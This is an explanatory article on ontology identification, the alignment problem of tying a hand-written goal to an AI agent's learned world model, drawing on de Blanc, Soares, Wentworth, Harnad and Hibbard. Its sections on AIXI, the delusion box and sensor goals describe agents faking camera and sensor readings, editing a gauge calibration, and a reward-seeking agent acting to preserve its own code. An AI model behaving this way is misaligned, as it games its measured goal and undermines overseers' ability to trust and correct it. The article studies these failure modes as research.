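# Ontology identification: keeping a hand-written goal meaningful when an AI agent learns its own world model

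## What is ontology identification, and which agents need it?

Ontology identification is the problem of connecting a goal that people wrote in their own terms to the world model an AI agent learned for itself, and keeping them connected as the model changes. An ontology here is the set of basic categories and states a model uses to describe the world. One model might describe it in terms of atoms and bonds, another in terms of rooms and doors, and a neural network's model in terms of a few hundred unlabeled numbers. People write goals using words like "diamond" or "person", but the agent predicts and plans using the ontology it learned in training, which may have no category for "diamond".

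The problem is most acute for designed agents, whose goal and planner are written by hand even if the world model is learned. Such designs appeal to people who worry about what AI systems will end up pursuing, because anyone can read the goal in the code. But reading the goal is informative only if its terms refer to the right things in the world model.

### The parts of a designed agent

A designed agent has four parts. The encoder turns sensor data, such as the pixels of a camera image, into a latent state z, a list of numbers that represents the current state of the surroundings. The world model takes z and a possible action and predicts the next latent state. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* likens this part to a snow globe inside the machine, in which the system can try out a decision before acting on it. The utility function U gives each state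 a number, higher for more desirable states. The planner searches through many possible sequences of actions. It uses the world model to predict the outcome of each sequence, scores that outcome with U, and acts on the best one.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, sketched much the same agent in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015). It has a causal model built from data, some method for rating outcomes, and a rule that executes the action with the best-rated outcome. Yann LeCun's more recent proposal is for the same kind of agent, with a hard-wired cost in place of U.

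Now look at what passes from part to part. Write S for the set of states that the designers had in mind when they wrote U, and Z for the set of latent states. U takes a member of S and returns a number. The planner has only members of Z to offer. So U(z) is not a low score or a mistaken score. It has no value at all, much as a program that sorts postal addresses has no output for a photograph. The designers need a translation map φ, a function from Z to S. With φ in hand the planner can do its job:

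choose the actions that maximise U(φ(z)), where z is the latent state that the world model predicts for those actions.

The notation follows Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), where φ maps an agent's new ontology to its old one and the composite U∘φ scores the new states.

Training supplies the encoder and the world model, and the designers supply U and the planner, but neither supplies φ. A network can learn to predict its next camera image without ever producing a table of what its numbers stand for, and the designers cannot write that table unless they already know how to read z. The planner makes the job harder because it searches for the latent state that scores highest. If φ misreads a few odd states as very good, the search will tend to steer towards them, so a φ that is right on average may not be accurate enough.

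### The diamond example

The standard example is an agent whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website founded by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the usual definition of the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

The article also describes a model in which this goal would be easy to write. The model is a list of tokens, one per atom. Each token has an integer for the type of atom, such as 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. U is then a few lines of code that go through the list and count every 6 whose bond list contains exactly four other 6s. Arbital rightly calls this set-up unrealistic, but it usefully illustrates S, the kind of state for which people can write a utility function. A neural network's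 latent state consists of numbers whose meaning nobody assigned, without tokens or bond lists.

Researchers use the goal of filling the universe with diamond because it can be defined precisely, not because they want that outcome. If an agent with the goal "make people flourish" went wrong, its designers could struggle to tell whether they had defined flourishing badly or whether the definition had failed to connect to the agent's model. Diamond can be defined about as well as anything can, so a failure would suggest a problem with the connection. The article also removes other difficulties by assuming that the agent has unlimited computing power and that its world contains no other agents like it. It concludes that people who cannot solve the problem for diamond probably cannot solve it for anything more complicated.

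That conclusion is plausible but not certain, because how hard something is to define differs from how hard it is to find in a model. A network that learns from street video may well develop some internal representation of people, but it is much less likely to develop one of carbon bonds.

The article separates two difficulties that are easy to confuse in the example. The first, *unknown substrate*, is that we may not know what diamond is ultimately made of. A carbon atom has six protons in its nucleus, and protons consist of quarks, but physicists may yet find something underneath quarks. A definition based on today's physics could therefore rest on the wrong fundamental objects. The second, *unknown representation*, is that we may not know how the agent's model encodes diamond, even if we know perfectly well what diamond is.

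Either difficulty can exist without the other. Even if physics were complete, the engineers would still have to interpret a list of unlabelled numbers, and a surprise about the nature of carbon could leave U counting the wrong thing even if the model were as readable as the token list. For agents that people might build soon, unknown representation looks like the more urgent difficulty. It is present before the agent has discovered anything, and it returns whenever further training changes how the model encodes information. Arbital similarly argues that an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it found new physics.

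### Why not write the model by hand?

Designers could avoid a learned model that nobody can read by writing the world model themselves. If they gave it a category called "diamond" and wrote U in the same vocabulary, they would not need φ.

De Blanc writes that an agent with a fixed ontology "is not a very powerful agent". Designers can assign utilities by hand only to states they understand. They usually understand the states in an ontology they wrote, but may not understand those in one the agent learned. A fixed, hand-written ontology therefore makes the goal easier to specify but limits what the agent can do. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, notes that the world looked Newtonian to physicists of earlier centuries, and argues that an agent meant to go beyond its programmers' knowledge cannot have their present physics built in as a premise. *Embedded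 Agency* (2019) starts from a similar case, a real-world goal that requires the system to work out many things its designers do not know.

Another reason, which doesn't depend on new physics, is that people are bad at writing down what they know. Soares remarks that a hand-written rule for recognising a cat in a video is "difficult if not impossible", whereas a system can learn to recognise cats from examples. The best-known attempt to write such knowledge by hand is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. He and his staff spent decades entering millions of common-sense facts as statements in a formal language. Cyc found some commercial uses but did not become the general common-sense reasoner Lenat had hoped for, and most of the field moved to systems that learn from data.

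Some agents therefore don't need ontology identification. An agent with a fixed, hand-built model doesn't, though the fixed model limits what it can do. Neither does an agent whose goal concerns only its own sensor readings, because the format of the readings stays the same when the model changes. But such a goal can involve diamonds only through readings such as pictures of them. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, names two further conditions for needing ontology identification, the capacity to learn and autonomy. As long as programmers control each change to the model, they can adjust the goal by hand, and Pärnpuu judged that programmers still had this control over the systems of the time.

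Pärnpuu also considers "open-ended" systems, whose builders want the goals to evolve, and argues that even these need a link from goal to action that survives a change of model. The argument seems weaker for these systems, because losing a particular goal matters much less to the builders if nobody wanted it preserved.

An unsigned commenter on the Arbital article raises a more serious objection to the whole framing, calling the problem an artifact of the diamond example. The commenter argues that because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write out a model of the world and point at the diamonds in it, which everybody agrees is a dead end for human values. An agent that had learned from its perceptions what "programmer" refers to could presumably learn it again the same way after its model of physics changed.

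The comment gives a good reason not to rely on hand-written goals, but a weaker reason to dismiss the ontology identification problem. Soares finds the same gap in agents that learn their values from labelled examples, because they still need some method for locating, in their world models, the things the labels refer to. The commenter also grants that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a problem. So learning the goal may change how φ is produced, but the planner still needs something that serves the same function as φ.

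### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why S is not so easy either, though so far we have treated it as the easy half, where people know what they mean.

Wentworth models a person as an idealised reasoner with a causal world model, a network of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. The person picks actions to maximise expected utility, where utility is a function of those variables. Most of the variables are latent, meaning the person infers them without observing them directly. For example, the person infers trees, cars and other people's happiness to explain the light their eyes register. Even a perfect reasoner could not deduce the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

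People care about the true values of these hidden variables, not anyone's estimates of them. Someone who wants a friend to be happy wants actual happiness, not a grimace that looks like a smile. The same person may value the happiness of strangers they will never meet and could not check on. Wentworth explains how a finite mind can do this by comparing the model to a program that expands a part of itself only when a question requires it. To choose well, the person only needs to compute how utility changes with the things the choice affects.

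The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Sometimes nothing corresponds to a variable. For example, a person can sincerely want ghosts to be happy, but no improvement in the AI's model will find any ghosts. A variable for trees is more likely to have a counterpart, because "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the planet and helps with prediction, so even an alien with a very different model could notice it.

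An AI that is supposed to serve such a person will predict as poorly as the person does if it plans with the person's model. If it instead plans with a better model of its own, that model may not define the variables that the person's utility depends on.

In the notation above, S is therefore the state space of the designers' own mental model. φ maps the agent's model to the designers' model rather than to the world, and either model may be wrong about what exists. In practice, people do cope when part of their own model collapses. Pärnpuu gives the example of a devout Christian who loses her faith and goes on helping the poor for other reasons. But Wentworth's idealised person has no procedure for doing that, and de Blanc ends his paper by asking what procedure people use.

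### Wrong goals and goals with nothing to attach to

Ontology identification is easy to confuse with, but different from, the more familiar problem of people giving an AI the wrong goal. In Soares's example of the familiar problem, a very capable system is given the task of eliminating cancer cells from a human body without harming the patient. The goal as written does not rule out kidnapping people to experiment on. The agent's model may represent kidnapping well, but U is wrong because it takes no account of it.

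The diamond agent's U counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours, which is exactly what its designers wanted. But if the learned model has no part that stands for carbon atoms, or loses that part when it moves from atoms to protons, neutrons and electrons, U has nothing to count even though it is correct. Every outcome then scores zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. A faulty φ can be worse, because the agent will competently pursue whatever φ wrongly identifies as diamond.

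An observer might not be able to tell such an agent from one with a bad goal, but the two need quite different repairs. A careful reader of the cancer goal could in principle spot the omission and add a clause. The same reader would find no mistake in the diamond goal, and adding clauses about carbon would not help, because they would depend on φ as much as the original does.

### Where the term comes from

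De Blanc wrote his paper at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, as MIRI was then called, and credits conversations with Roko Mijic in 2009. He used the term "ontological crisis" for the situation of an agent that has adopted a new model in which its old goal may be undefined. He offered a method for translating the goal in small models, which he called ad hoc.

"Ontology identification" became the name of a research problem in MIRI's technical reports. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set it out formally in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They ask how to find the ontology of a given goal within a given world model, and which kinds of model allow this. De Blanc had asked what happens when an agent replaces a model that its programmers understood. Soares and Fallenstein's question is broader because it already applies to the agent's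 first model.

Soares's two papers followed in January 2015. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents the one on realistic world models as the fifth of six reports on the institute's agenda. *The Value Learning Problem*, which came out a week later, credits de Blanc with introducing the problem. The Arbital article then gave the diamond version the form most people now encounter. Pärnpuu cites the article as of 2016 and attributes it to Yudkowsky, though the site let others edit the page. He also doubted that the name covers a single problem. Some changes of model alter the level of detail, such as replacing atoms with subatomic particles, while others keep the same level of detail but alter the context in which a goal makes sense. He expected these to need different solutions, some much easier than others.

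## Can a goal get its meaning from the agent's sensors?

A camera delivers pixels in the same format even when the agent's world model changes. Designers who can't rely on the categories of a learned model might therefore tie the goal to the sensors. They could use sensor readings to define "diamond" for the agent. Or they could leave the word out and have the agent maximise a score computed directly from the readings, which is how reinforcement learning usually works. Both approaches have the same problem, which is that a capable planner can often change the sensor readings without changing the thing the designers care about.

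### Harnad's dictionary

Symbol grounding is the problem of how a symbol inside a system comes to be about something in the world, without a human reader supplying the meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Looking up one unknown character leads only to more unknown characters. A person who already speaks another language might manage it, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, but Harnad thought it impossible for someone with no first language. He argued that a program that manipulates symbols purely by their shape is in the same position as that second learner. People can read its output as being about horses, but they supply that meaning themselves.

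Harnad's proposed solution starts from sensor input. Its lowest level consists of iconic representations, which are copies of the shapes that objects cast on the retina. A viewer can use these to judge how alike two views are, but not to recognise a horse, because the icons of horses, mules and donkeys blend into one another. Recognition needs categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever a viewer might confuse with them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from icons paired with feedback about the right names.

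A name attached to such a detector is an elementary symbol, and elementary symbols can be combined to define others. Harnad's example is "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes". Someone who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight from this formula alone, so "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes".

Engineers can now easily build something like this by training an image classifier on labelled photographs of diamonds and writing U in terms of its output. But a horse painted with stripes also satisfies the zebra formula, which becomes a problem when the detector is used as a goal. A tourist on safari is unlikely to meet a painted horse, but an agent whose goal is to have as many zebras as possible has a reason to paint horses.

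The philosophers Taddeo and Floridi raised a different objection in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005). They reviewed eight proposed solutions and concluded that all of them failed what they call the zero semantical commitment condition. Roughly, a solution may not build meanings into the system in advance or import them from someone who already has them. Harnad's network could fail this condition because the feedback about names has to come from a teacher who already knows which pictures show horses.

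This matters much less for ontology identification than for a theory of the mind. Designers would accept an imported meaning for "diamond" as long as it attached to the right part of the agent's model. Harnad wrote in a footnote that grounding is a problem for models of the mind and not for AI in general. An automated dictionary, for example, can be useful even if its entries mean nothing to the machine, because a person reads them. An autonomous agent is a harder case because no person interprets its goal each time the planner compares two outcomes. The agent doesn't need to understand diamonds, but the word in its goal has to stay linked to actual diamonds without a person interpreting it.

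### Are a neural network's vectors about anything?

Harnad's symbols were discrete tokens, but a modern network computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers such as the latent state z. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) asked whether vectors are any better connected to the world. They distinguish five things that people call grounding. Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world that it represents. The other four connect a word only to other representations: sensory and motor representations, other words, an entry in a knowledge base, or the understanding that two speakers share. By the referential standard, Harnad's answer is incomplete, because linking the symbol "horse" to an icon links one internal representation to another.

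Coelho Mollo and Millière support this with a thought experiment about the "sensorigraph", an imaginary brain implant that records everything a person perceives and does. Millions of people have one from birth, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of a recording from what came before. Its representation of "football" would have rich links to how a pitch looks and how the body moves in a kick. Yet the network has only processed recordings, much as a language model has only processed text. They grant that the recordings carry far more information about the world than text does, but treat this as a difference of degree.

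The peer-reviewed version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for connecting an internal state to something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing through a causal link, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Neurons in the visual cortex, for example, respond to edges, and evolution favoured them because they did. The history matters because it makes error possible. A neuron that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene, because its function is to indicate edges. Smoke from a smoke machine doesn't misrepresent anything, because smoke doesn't have the function of indicating fire.

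The paper argues that language models can meet both conditions without cameras or bodies. Text carries information about the world because its writers live in it, and developers often fine-tune models for factual accuracy, which favours internal states that track how things are.

Several critics reply that the models' words connect to the world only through people. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that theories of this kind became credible as accounts of animals, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, whereas training selects language models for producing adequate language. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, make a similar point formally. Their diagram shows two routes from a question to claims about possible worlds, one through a person and one through a language model. Only the person has an arrow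 for experience, which runs directly to the world. They conclude that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem by exploiting content that people had already grounded. Harnad takes a similar view in *Language Writ Large* (2024), where he calls a language model a kind of super-dictionary that is itself ungrounded but useful to readers whose own words are grounded.

The critics seem right that the connection is borrowed, but a borrowed connection would be good enough for a goal. Most people who can talk about quarks got the word from books and other people's instruments, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in a later blog post on their paper. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, raised a different difficulty, which is that engineers also choose the internal states of a PID controller, the standard device for holding a quantity at a set value, because those states guide successful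 behaviour. If that is enough for grounding, grounding is easy to achieve, and designers should not expect too much from it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière warn in the post that a model with pixel input still needs the right training history to represent more than patterns in the pixels. They add that the contents of a model's states may not match human concepts at all. So z could be well grounded, in the sense that it represents something real, without any part of it representing diamonds.

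An agent can also represent diamonds without pursuing them. Suppose training has given some internal state the function of detecting diamonds. When that state responds to a photograph of a diamond, it misrepresents the photograph as a diamond. But a planner that maximises the state's activation values the photograph as highly as a real diamond. The theory explains why the response is an error, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

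### AIXI and the reward channel

Some agents do without grounded words altogether, because their goals concern only their input. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of an agent with unlimited computing power. At each step AIXI receives an observation and a number, the reward. It considers every computer program that could turn its actions into its inputs and discards those that conflict with its history so far. Each remaining program q gets the weight

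2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits.

A program three bits shorter than another gets eight times the weight. AIXI then picks the action that leads to the highest weighted sum of future rewards, assuming it will keep choosing the same way.

No real computer could run this, but the definition shows how a goal can survive any change of model. One program might simulate atoms, another might simulate quantum fields, and others might do things that no person could follow. AIXI uses only each program's prediction of the next inputs, and these predictions all have the same format. If new evidence shifts most of the weight from atoms to quantum fields, the reward is still a number on the same channel, so the agent faces no ontological crisis and its designers don't need φ.

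The same feature makes it hard to give AIXI any other goal, because no general rule exists for extracting the number of diamonds from an arbitrary program. Restricting AIXI to hypotheses in one readable format, such as worlds of classical atoms, would help only as long as that format fit the evidence.

De Blanc considers using goals of this kind to avoid ontological crises but finds them unsatisfactory. He argues that designers care about changes in the environment, and that a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The signal also depends on a system outside the utility function, which the agent may try to manipulate. Yudkowsky illustrates the objection with the diamond agent. If its goal is to receive pictures of diamonds, it can build a device that takes over its webcam and shows it diamonds indefinitely, without adding any diamond to the universe.

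The agent's model can represent the photograph, the webcam and the absence of diamonds quite accurately, so the agent isn't fooled the way a person might be by a trick photograph. It prefers the photograph because its goal rewards pictures of diamonds. To get a goal that could always be defined in the agent's model, the designers accepted one that was wrong as written.

### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalized this objection in 2011. Their agents resemble AIXI, but a "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent's input. Through its actions, the agent can program the box to replace the true observations with the program's output, or leave the box alone so that observations pass through unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked what different types of agent would do with the box.

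A reinforcement-learning agent's score is the reward it receives on its input channel. It programs the box to output the maximum reward at every step, because no real achievement could give it a higher score.

A goal-seeking agent gets its utility when its observations first meet some fixed test, and it gets more for meeting the test sooner. Because the test applies to the observations, the agent can program the box to produce one that passes. This is possible even though the agent has a definite task and no stream of reward to collect, which might be expected to make it more robust.

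A prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next input. It uses the box too, because constant output from the box makes the input perfectly predictable.

The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which gets its score from observations that its hypotheses made improbable, since these help it rule hypotheses out. The agent programs whatever the box puts out, so watching the output teaches it nothing new about the world. It may experiment with the box to learn how it works, but it has no lasting use for it. This is encouraging for building an artificial scientist, because an agent has to stay in contact with the world to keep learning about it. It helps little with a goal about diamonds, because an agent can keep receiving the same picture without that contact.

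An agent that deludes itself could still be harmful. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment could overwrite. Once a reinforcement-learning agent controls the delusion box, its reward is secure as long as its code stays intact. They found that, under reasonable assumptions, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive.

### The faked picture and the real diamond

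Two agents with identical world models can choose different plans if one has a percept goal (a goal over sensor readings) and the other has a goal over modelled states. Suppose each has ten days, a camera pointed at a table, and two possible plans. The first is to grow a diamond, which takes six days and succeeds with probability 0.8. If it succeeds, the diamond lies in front of the camera for the remaining four days. The second is to fix a photograph of a diamond in front of the lens, which takes one day and always succeeds, leaving nine days of diamond pictures.

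The percept agent gets a point for each day the camera image looks like a diamond. The other agent gets a point for each real diamond on the table at the end of day ten.

| Plan | Expected score under the percept goal | Expected score under the goal over modelled states |
|---|---|---|
| Grow a diamond | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Fix a photograph in front of the lens | 1 × 9 = 9 | 0 |

The two agents agree on every prediction, but the percept agent chooses the photograph and the other agent grows the diamond. Letting the percept agent do both wouldn't help much, because once the photograph is up, the agent already earns every remaining point and a real diamond would add nothing to its score.

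Designers could try to repair the percept goal by adding sensors, such as scales, a hardness tester and a heat-conduction probe, and awarding a point only on days when all the readings match a diamond. Suppose the agent needs one day to fake each sensor. With k sensors, faking takes k days and earns 10 − k points. With six sensors, faking still earns more than growing a diamond, 4 points to 3.2. With seven, faking earns only 3, so the agent grows a diamond.

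So a percept goal can produce the right behaviour when faking the readings takes longer than doing the work. But this depends on how good the agent is at faking. If it learns to fake a sensor in half a day, faking all seven takes three and a half days and earns 6.5 points, so the designers need more sensors. An agent that improves with experience may well get better at both faking and doing the work, but nothing ensures that doing the work will keep earning more points.

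### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

The agent that grows the diamond has a model-based utility function. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) uses this term and proposes such functions as the way to avoid self-delusion. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history of observations and actions. It then computes utility from the states of that model rather than from the observations.

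In the delusion box case, a good model would represent the objects in the world, the box, and the observations that come out of the box. Reprogramming the box changes the predicted observations but not the predicted number of diamonds, so the agent gains nothing by faking them. It even has some reason to keep its camera accurate, because false images would make it harder to tell whether its attempts to make diamonds were working.

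This answers the delusion box problem, but doing so is harder than the worked example above suggests. The model in that example had, by assumption, an entry for the number of real diamonds on the table. In a learned model, that number has to come from φ, so the second agent's good behaviour depends on φ being right.

Hibbard acknowledged this when he first proposed the idea. Because the agent has to learn its model, designers can write the utility function only as specifications to match against structures in the model, and those specifications amount to assumptions about the environment. He thought these assumptions were acceptable for agents that people design to act in the physical world. That seems reasonable if the environment contains the things specified and the model represents them in a form the matching procedure can find, but ontology identification is mostly about whether those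 conditions hold.

Hibbard's own description of future AI suggests that the matching would be hard. He contrasts Google's self-driving car of the time, for which engineers built most of the model of roads and pedestrians, with an imagined system that talks to everyone and learns a model of their friendships and business relations. He expects that model to be "completely beyond the understanding of human minds". People who can't understand a model will struggle to say which of its structures represent friendships. Hibbard also proposes that agents learn human values statistically, but this doesn't remove the need for φ.

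Sensors may still be useful for building φ, even if they make a poor target. One suggestion is to define diamonds as whatever caused the diamond pictures in the agent's training data. This is better than valuing the pictures, because a model with explicit causes can distinguish a diamond from a picture of one. But every picture has a long chain of causes, including the diamond, the light that bounced off it, the lens, and the person who chose the picture. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the history of selection to pick out the right link, but in a training run that history may not identify a single link.

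If every picture labelled "diamond" in the training data shows a real diamond, the label could equally well mean that a diamond is present or that something is making the camera show one. A φ based on the second meaning would recreate the percept goal inside a model-based utility function, and the agent would go back to showing the camera a photograph. Designers could add pictures of fakes labelled as fakes, but only of fakes they recognise.

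### Where a sensor goal is good enough

Many machines work well with goals defined by sensor readings. A home thermostat turns the furnace on when the temperature reading falls below 70 degrees and off when it rises above that. The reading is only a proxy for a comfortable room, so a thermostat mounted above a radiator will leave the rest of the room cold. But the thermostat can only switch the furnace, which raises the reading by warming the air. A person could distort the reading by holding a candle near the sensor, but the thermostat has no action that would let it do the same.

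The same is true of many narrow industrial tasks. A controller that keeps the pressure in a tank at a set value can open and close a valve, and its engineers know every way the valve can affect the gauge. The percept goal works here, as it did with seven sensors, because the machine has no easier way to change the reading than to change the thing being measured. A limited model also gives some protection. Hibbard notes that the self-driving car's hand-built model could not represent any action that manipulates people, so its planner could not have found one.

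For a few tasks, the sensor reading is also close to what people want. Noise-cancelling headphones use a microphone near the ear to help keep unwanted sound there low. The wearer wants quiet at the ear, so a goal defined by the microphone's reading leaves out very little of what the wearer wants.

A more capable controller can lose this protection even if its goal stays the same. Suppose engineers replace the tank controller with an agent that learns a model of the whole plant, and they let it edit the gauge's calibration table. The agent's goal is still to keep the reading at the set value, but the easiest way to do that may now be to edit the table, whatever the pressure in the tank.

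## What happens to a goal when the model's categories change?

Designers who distrust sensor goals can instead restrict the agent to world models in a format they can read, such as a list of atoms and their bonds. They can then write a U that counts the diamonds in the model, and they need no φ until the agent learns something the format can't express.

### An agent that believes only in atoms

Arbital describes a design of this kind called AIXI-atomic. Unlike AIXI, its hypotheses are simulated universes of classical atoms, roughly the physics of 1900, instead of arbitrary programs, and it maximises the expected amount of diamond instead of reward. The tutorial version of the article, *Ontology identification* on the discussion forum LessWrong, allows each simulation up to 10^100 particles.

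The example also makes other assumptions that favor the designers. They patch the simulated physics until it reproduces everything they have observed so far. The agent runs on a single indestructible computer, and it can convert simulated light falling on a simulated webcam into predicted camera data.

Now suppose the agent sees experiments that depend on atomic nuclei and quantum effects. Hypotheses in which the webcam simply looks at ordinary atoms predict the wrong results, so they lose weight. A physicist would propose that atoms have parts, but AIXI-atomic can't, because none of its hypotheses contains anything smaller than an atom. It could keep the old physics and add an exception for each surprising result, but exceptions make a hypothesis longer, and every extra bit halves its weight.

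Classical atoms can form a computer, and a computer can simulate quantum physics. So one of the agent's hypotheses is a universe containing an enormous computer of classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The description of this computer is long, but it is included only once, while the alternative needs a separate exception for each surprising result. If, for illustration, each exception took 20 bits and the computer took 10,000, the computer would be the shorter explanation after more than 500 surprises. As experiments accumulate, this hypothesis ends up with most of the weight.

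The hypothesis is the simplest account of the data that the agent's format permits. Although people find it silly, the agent hasn't made a reasoning mistake.

But the goal now refers to something else. Under the agent's best hypothesis, a diamond in its laboratory is a pattern in the giant computer's memory and contains none of the carbon that U counts. That carbon is in the outer universe, around the computer. The agent will choose the actions it expects to produce the most diamond there. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious what behaviour this would lead to, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that behaviour filled the real universe with diamond.

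### Why a wider range of hypotheses doesn't help

An obvious repair lets the agent believe in quarks but leaves its choices exactly the same. Suppose we let the agent consider universes made of quarks as well, and U returns some constant k for every such universe because none of them contains basic carbon atoms.

To see why, write C for the hypotheses with basic atoms and Q for the hypotheses with quarks. The expected utility of an action a is

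EU(a) = Σ P(h)·U(h, a) over h in C, plus k·P(Q).

The second term is the same for every action, so it can't affect which action ranks highest. Setting P(Q) to zero removes that term and scales up the remaining probabilities. This multiplies the first term by the same positive number for every action, so the ranking of actions doesn't change.

Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it lives in a quark universe, and k is 0. One action would make a thousand diamonds, but only if the agent is right about quarks. Another would make one diamond, but only if the world consists of basic atoms. The first action scores 0 and the second scores 0.001, so the agent takes the second. An agent that had never considered quarks would score the two actions 0 and 1 and make the same choice. Arbital therefore says that AIXI-atomic cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

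An agent whose goal no longer fits its model will do nothing only if U returns the same value under every hypothesis to which the agent still assigns probability. If it assigns even a little probability to the old physics, a planner that maximises expected utility will base all its decisions on that possibility.

In 2011, Stuart Armstrong, who studied such crises at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ranked their possible outcomes by danger in a table that Pärnpuu reproduces. He saw no danger in an agent that could no longer make sense of the world, though he thought this outcome very unlikely. He rated the danger as very high if the utility function is scrambled but the agent can still influence its value. He ranked a utility function with a lot of noise added as the worst case, because people would find the change hard to detect. The ranking is his judgement rather than a measurement,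 but it fits the example. Designers would notice at once if a diamond agent halted, but they might not notice a problem if it kept making things that resembled diamonds.

### De Blanc's translation method

The designers wanted the agent to conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and some electrons around it, and then to keep counting carbon atoms. Arbital calls getting an agent to do this "utility rebinding". De Blanc had already worked out a method for it in very small models.

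His method applies to finite state models, which have a fixed list of n hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action x, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on x and the current state. The new state then produces a sensor reading, with probabilities that depend on that state.

Two kinds of matrix describe such a model completely. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that x takes the model from state j to state i. The model also has one output matrix A, whose entry in row r and column j is the probability that state j produces reading r. Every column is therefore a probability distribution. De Blanc assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, so the old and new models have the same actions and readings.

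People defined U on the old model, O₀, and the new model is O₁. The translation map φ takes each state of O₁ to a probability distribution over the states of O₀. As a matrix, φ has a row for each old state and a column for each new state. If U is a row of values for the old states, then Uφ is a row of values for the new states, each a weighted average of old values.

Many matrices have the right shape, so de Blanc needs a way to choose one. He requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the structures are identical, φ should match them state for state, and if they are nearly identical, φ should come close to such a match. He argues that two models of the same reality should resemble each other.

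To measure the resemblance, he adds a reverse map from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. Each model should then be able to simulate the other. If a state of the new model is translated into the old model with φ, changed by action x there, and translated back, the result should be close to the new model's own prediction. This means φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The readings should also agree, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. The same must hold in the other direction.

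De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, this is

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

It is zero when the two are the same, and it grows as q gives less probability to things that really happen. If q rules out something that p allows, the divergence is infinite. For example, if a coin is fair and someone believes it lands heads 75 per cent of the time, the divergence is about 0.21 bits per toss. For a pair of matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. He then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

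Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹).

The formula printed in his paper has an extra matrix in both output terms, so their dimensions don't match. The version above follows his written explanation.

### A corridor that grows by one place

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is standing in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensors tell it only whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or at neither. Its matrix for stepping right is:

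| To | From place 1 | From place 2 | From place 3 | From place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Place 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Place 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Place 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent's goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

To find φ, de Blanc used a hill-climbing program, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. It stopped at several different local optima. The best result from ten runs was this φ:

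| Old place | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gives place 4 a value of 1 and every other place 0, so the translated goal is the bottom row of the table. It gives 1 to the new right end and 0 everywhere else, as de Blanc thought it should.

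This works mostly because of the sensors. In the new corridor, place 5 always produces the reading "right end", and in the old one only place 4 does. Any φ that sent new place 5 partly to another old place would predict the reading less well, and the output terms would penalise it. The left end works the same way. The three new middle places all produce the reading "neither end", so φ has to map them to the two old middle places.

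Only the transitions can determine how the middle places correspond, and they can't do it perfectly because the two corridors don't match, so the published φ is a compromise. For example, a step right from new place 3 should lead to new place 4. φ sends new place 3 to old place 2 with probability 0.503 and to old place 3 with probability about 0.50, and the step moves these to old places 3 and 4. De Blanc's reverse map then sends old place 3 to new place 4 with probability 0.715, and old place 4 to new place 5 with certainty. The correct result, new place 4, therefore gets a probability of 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36, while new place 5 gets about 0.50.

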